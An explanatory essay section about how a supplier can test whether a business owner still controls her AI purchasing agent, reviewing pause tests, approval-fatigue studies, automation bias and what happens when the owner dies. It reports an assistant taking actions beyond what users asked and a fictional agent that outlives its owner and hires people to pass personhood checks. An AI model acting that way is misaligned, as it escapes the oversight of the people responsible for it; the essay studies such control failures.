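Other mechanisms test different parts.

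| Mechanism | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry with a new face scan | She is alive and reachable | Whether she knows what the agent does |
| Revocation list | Whether anyone has cancelled the grant | Whether she could cancel it if she wanted to |
| Question on a separate channel | She is reachable and knows about the orders | Whether she could stop them |
| Requested pause | She can stop the agent, and it stops | Whether she is paying attention |
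| Second approver | Another person is reachable | Whether either of them looked closely |

A revocation list, which records cancelled credentials, is useful even if the agent ignores Maria, because a supplier that checks the list will refuse the agent's next order once she has cancelled the grant. But the grant's absence from the list is weak evidence that she is in control, since it would be absent both if she were happy with the agent and if she were in a coma and unable to cancel. If the supplier downloads the list once a day, a cancellation takes 12 hours on average to reach the supplier, and the agent can perform another 20 acts in that time.

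The supplier can test what Maria knows by ringing her on a number that only she answers and asking what she has ordered since March and whether she wants to change anything. An open question is better than "Is everything all right with your orders?", because she could say yes to that without knowing what they were. The supplier can compare her answer with its own records, but it can't check what she knows about the agent's dealings with anyone else. She may also be reading from a summary that her agent wrote.

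The supplier could also ask Maria to pause the agent. It would choose a time at random, send her the request on a channel the agent can't read, and then ask the agent a routine question. If the agent normally replies within ten minutes nine times out of ten, it would miss that deadline about one time in ten without being paused. It would miss it in two such tests only about once in a hundred, if the delays are independent. The agent should then answer once Maria restarts it, which would make it less likely that a crash caused the silence.

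A successful pause is the most direct evidence of the third and fourth parts, though I would limit what a supplier infers from it.

The test shows that the agent stopped on one quiet afternoon, not that it would stop halfway through a job or after someone had misled it with hidden text. The supplier also can't see whether the agent kept dealing with other firms during the pause. Each test interrupts Maria's business, so a supplier could reasonably ask for one when the contract starts and perhaps once or twice afterwards, but not every week.

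### Approval without attention

Maria might offer to approve every order herself. That would be good evidence of control if she read the orders, but people who approve an agent's actions often don't look closely. The best measurements of this come from programmers, whose coding agents ask permission before running commands or changing files.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests to run commands. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early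 in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than Maria would with her own money. Anthropic also published the results to support a product change. Since August, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have used an automated check by default instead of asking the user each time. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. If Maria's agent worked this way, she might well be safer, but the supplier could no longer assume that she had seen an action just because it was approved.

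The experiment also suggests that a second approver might add little. If two people each independently catch 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, together they catch about 25 percent (1 − 0.864²). If each catches 5 percent, together they catch about 10 percent. These figures may be too high for approvers who rely on the same display, as at Bybit, because they don't fail independently.

Independent surveys also suggest that many people approve agents' requests without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64 percent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly as high, at 61 percent, among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno,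 Gao and colleagues, 2026), 48 percent of 107 practitioners said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true figures may be worse.

Users also can't judge some requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A short command can run a script whose contents the user never sees. Maria would have the same difficulty with a request to "update the supplier agreement".

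Maria isn't a programmer, so Yan's experiment is closer to her situation. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40 percent of these extra actions (96 of 238). Some may have found them helpful, since most approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they approved 32 percent.

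Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" 81 percent of the time, and when the assistant then asked, they approved 67 percent of the extra actions. Participants reported high control under every arrangement Yan tested, so if the supplier asks Maria whether she feels in control, a confident yes is weak evidence that she is.

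### Why people miss mistakes

People can miss errors even when they are trying to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. The automatic tests passed despite the defects, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

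A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest Maria would check her agent closely after a wrong delivery and then soon relax.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among even the most experienced.

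The effort of disagreeing matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. If Maria can approve an order with one tap but has to explain a refusal, she will probably refuse less often than she should.

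The strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. Everyone identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets relied on the algorithm more appropriately than the public did. Their training may explain this, but the study can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the two groups.

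### Supervising by interrupting

A low rate of refusals would matter less if people supervised their agents in another way. Anthropic's study of how people use its coding agent, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also switched on automatic approval more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for problems instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

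Independent data show that many users do intervene. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in another 45.7 percent. These developers were early adopters working on public projects, so they may supervise more actively than most. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent.

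Someone who watches an agent and interrupts it when it goes wrong may have more control than someone who approves every request without reading it. But that control lasts only while the person is watching, and Maria is asleep when her agent places an order at two in the morning. Watching also works better for visible mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, but only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky command.

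One real interruption gives the supplier better evidence that Maria is still in control than many approvals would. If she noticed a wrong order last month and stopped the agent before it placed another, she was reachable, knew what it was doing, could tell it to stop and saw it stop. The supplier could ask when she last stopped the agent and compare her answer with its own record of cancelled orders. The agent's logs might help too, but only a fifth of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

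### If Maria dies or falls ill

Death removes all four parts of control at once, and the AI agent may carry on as before. Under US common law, as the American Law Institute summarises it, a principal's death ends an agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. A counterparty who hasn't heard about the death may still be able to rely on apparent authority. German law presumes that a mandate survives the principal's death unless the parties have agreed otherwise. In many US states, a written power of attorney continues when the principal loses capacity unless it provides otherwise, because people often grant one for that situation.

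These rules assume that the agent is a person who can learn that the principal has died. It is unclear whether software that has processed a condolence email has notice of Maria's death. If her firm is a company, the company is the principal and survives her, so its contracts continue. If she trades in her own name, her heirs will normally take over her rights and debts. Either way, the agent may keep placing valid orders for weeks before her family finds the password needed to stop it.

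Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine a more extreme case in their speculative fiction *Agent Inheritance Protocol*. Its agents run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers that no single person can shut down. Such an agent can hold its own money and pay for its own computing, so it can keep running after its owner's bank card stops working. Hu and Fangting call an agent that has outlived its principal "feral".

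They respond with an invented technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. The heir can claim the agent by proving that the owner has died. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote to choose a new owner. They point out flaws in their own design: a thief could forge a death certificate to take over a living person's agents, or hide a real death and keep the profits, and an heir would have a motive for murder. A supposedly dead owner can cancel the transfer by proving she is alive, but this fails in their last scenario, in which an agent hires people to pass the personhood checks and becomes its own heir.

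None of this is evidence of what agents do today, but it shows how much trouble comes from having to prove a death. Renewal avoids that trouble for an ordinary agent like Maria's. If she dies, the grant lapses within a week, and nobody has to present a certificate. The grant also lapses if she spends two weeks in hospital and recovers, so she can name a deputy who can renew it or stop the agent, and give the supplier the deputy's number.

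### Should the supplier check control or rely on liability?

Some suppliers would say, with good reason, that Maria's control over her agent is her own business as long as she pays. She can see what the agent is doing and the supplier can't, so it makes sense for her to bear the cost when it goes wrong. Having to pay for orders she couldn't stop also gives her a reason to set sensible limits and renewal periods. Suppliers don't normally ask whether a director reads her purchasing manager's orders, either. Checks also intrude on Maria's privacy, because a supplier that rings every week to ask whether she is well enough to run her agent will learn about her health. Asking can also weaken the supplier's legal position, because if it discovers that nobody is supervising the agent, it can no longer reasonably assume that the firm stands behind every order.

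Liability has its own weaknesses. It compensates victims only after the harm is done, and only up to what the firm has. They get little or nothing if Maria is bankrupt or was a stand-in for a client who has disappeared. Hu and Fangting point out that today's proposals for governing agents all assume the principal can be found. People outside the contract, such as strangers whom a runaway agent floods with messages, may never know whom to sue. Liability may also improve Maria's attention less than its supporters hope, given that bonuses didn't make Beck and colleagues' participants more accurate. The threat of a large loss might motivate her more than a small bonus would, though, and she could respond by setting a lower spending limit instead of reading more carefully.

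The choice depends mostly on how much the supplier stands to lose for good. Let *q* be the chance that Maria has lost control, *L* the supplier's loss if she has, *u* the share of it that the supplier can't recover from her firm, and *c* the cost of a check. If the check reliably reveals the problem, it is worth making when

*q* × *L* × *u* > *c*.

Suppose *q* is one in 500 and a phone call costs 10 euros in staff time. On a monthly order of 1,500 euros, the supplier might lose 1,000 euros and recover all but 200, so the call would save it 40 cents on average. If the agent suddenly orders specially printed boxes that cost 50,000 euros to make, and the firm could cover only 10,000 euros of the loss, the call would save the supplier 80 euros on average. These inputs are invented, but the two results are far enough apart that the conclusion would hold even if the inputs were quite inaccurate.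 The supplier can rely on liability and a short expiry for the monthly orders, and call Maria about the large one. Such an unusual order also makes it more likely that something has gone wrong, so the call is probably worth more than 80 euros.
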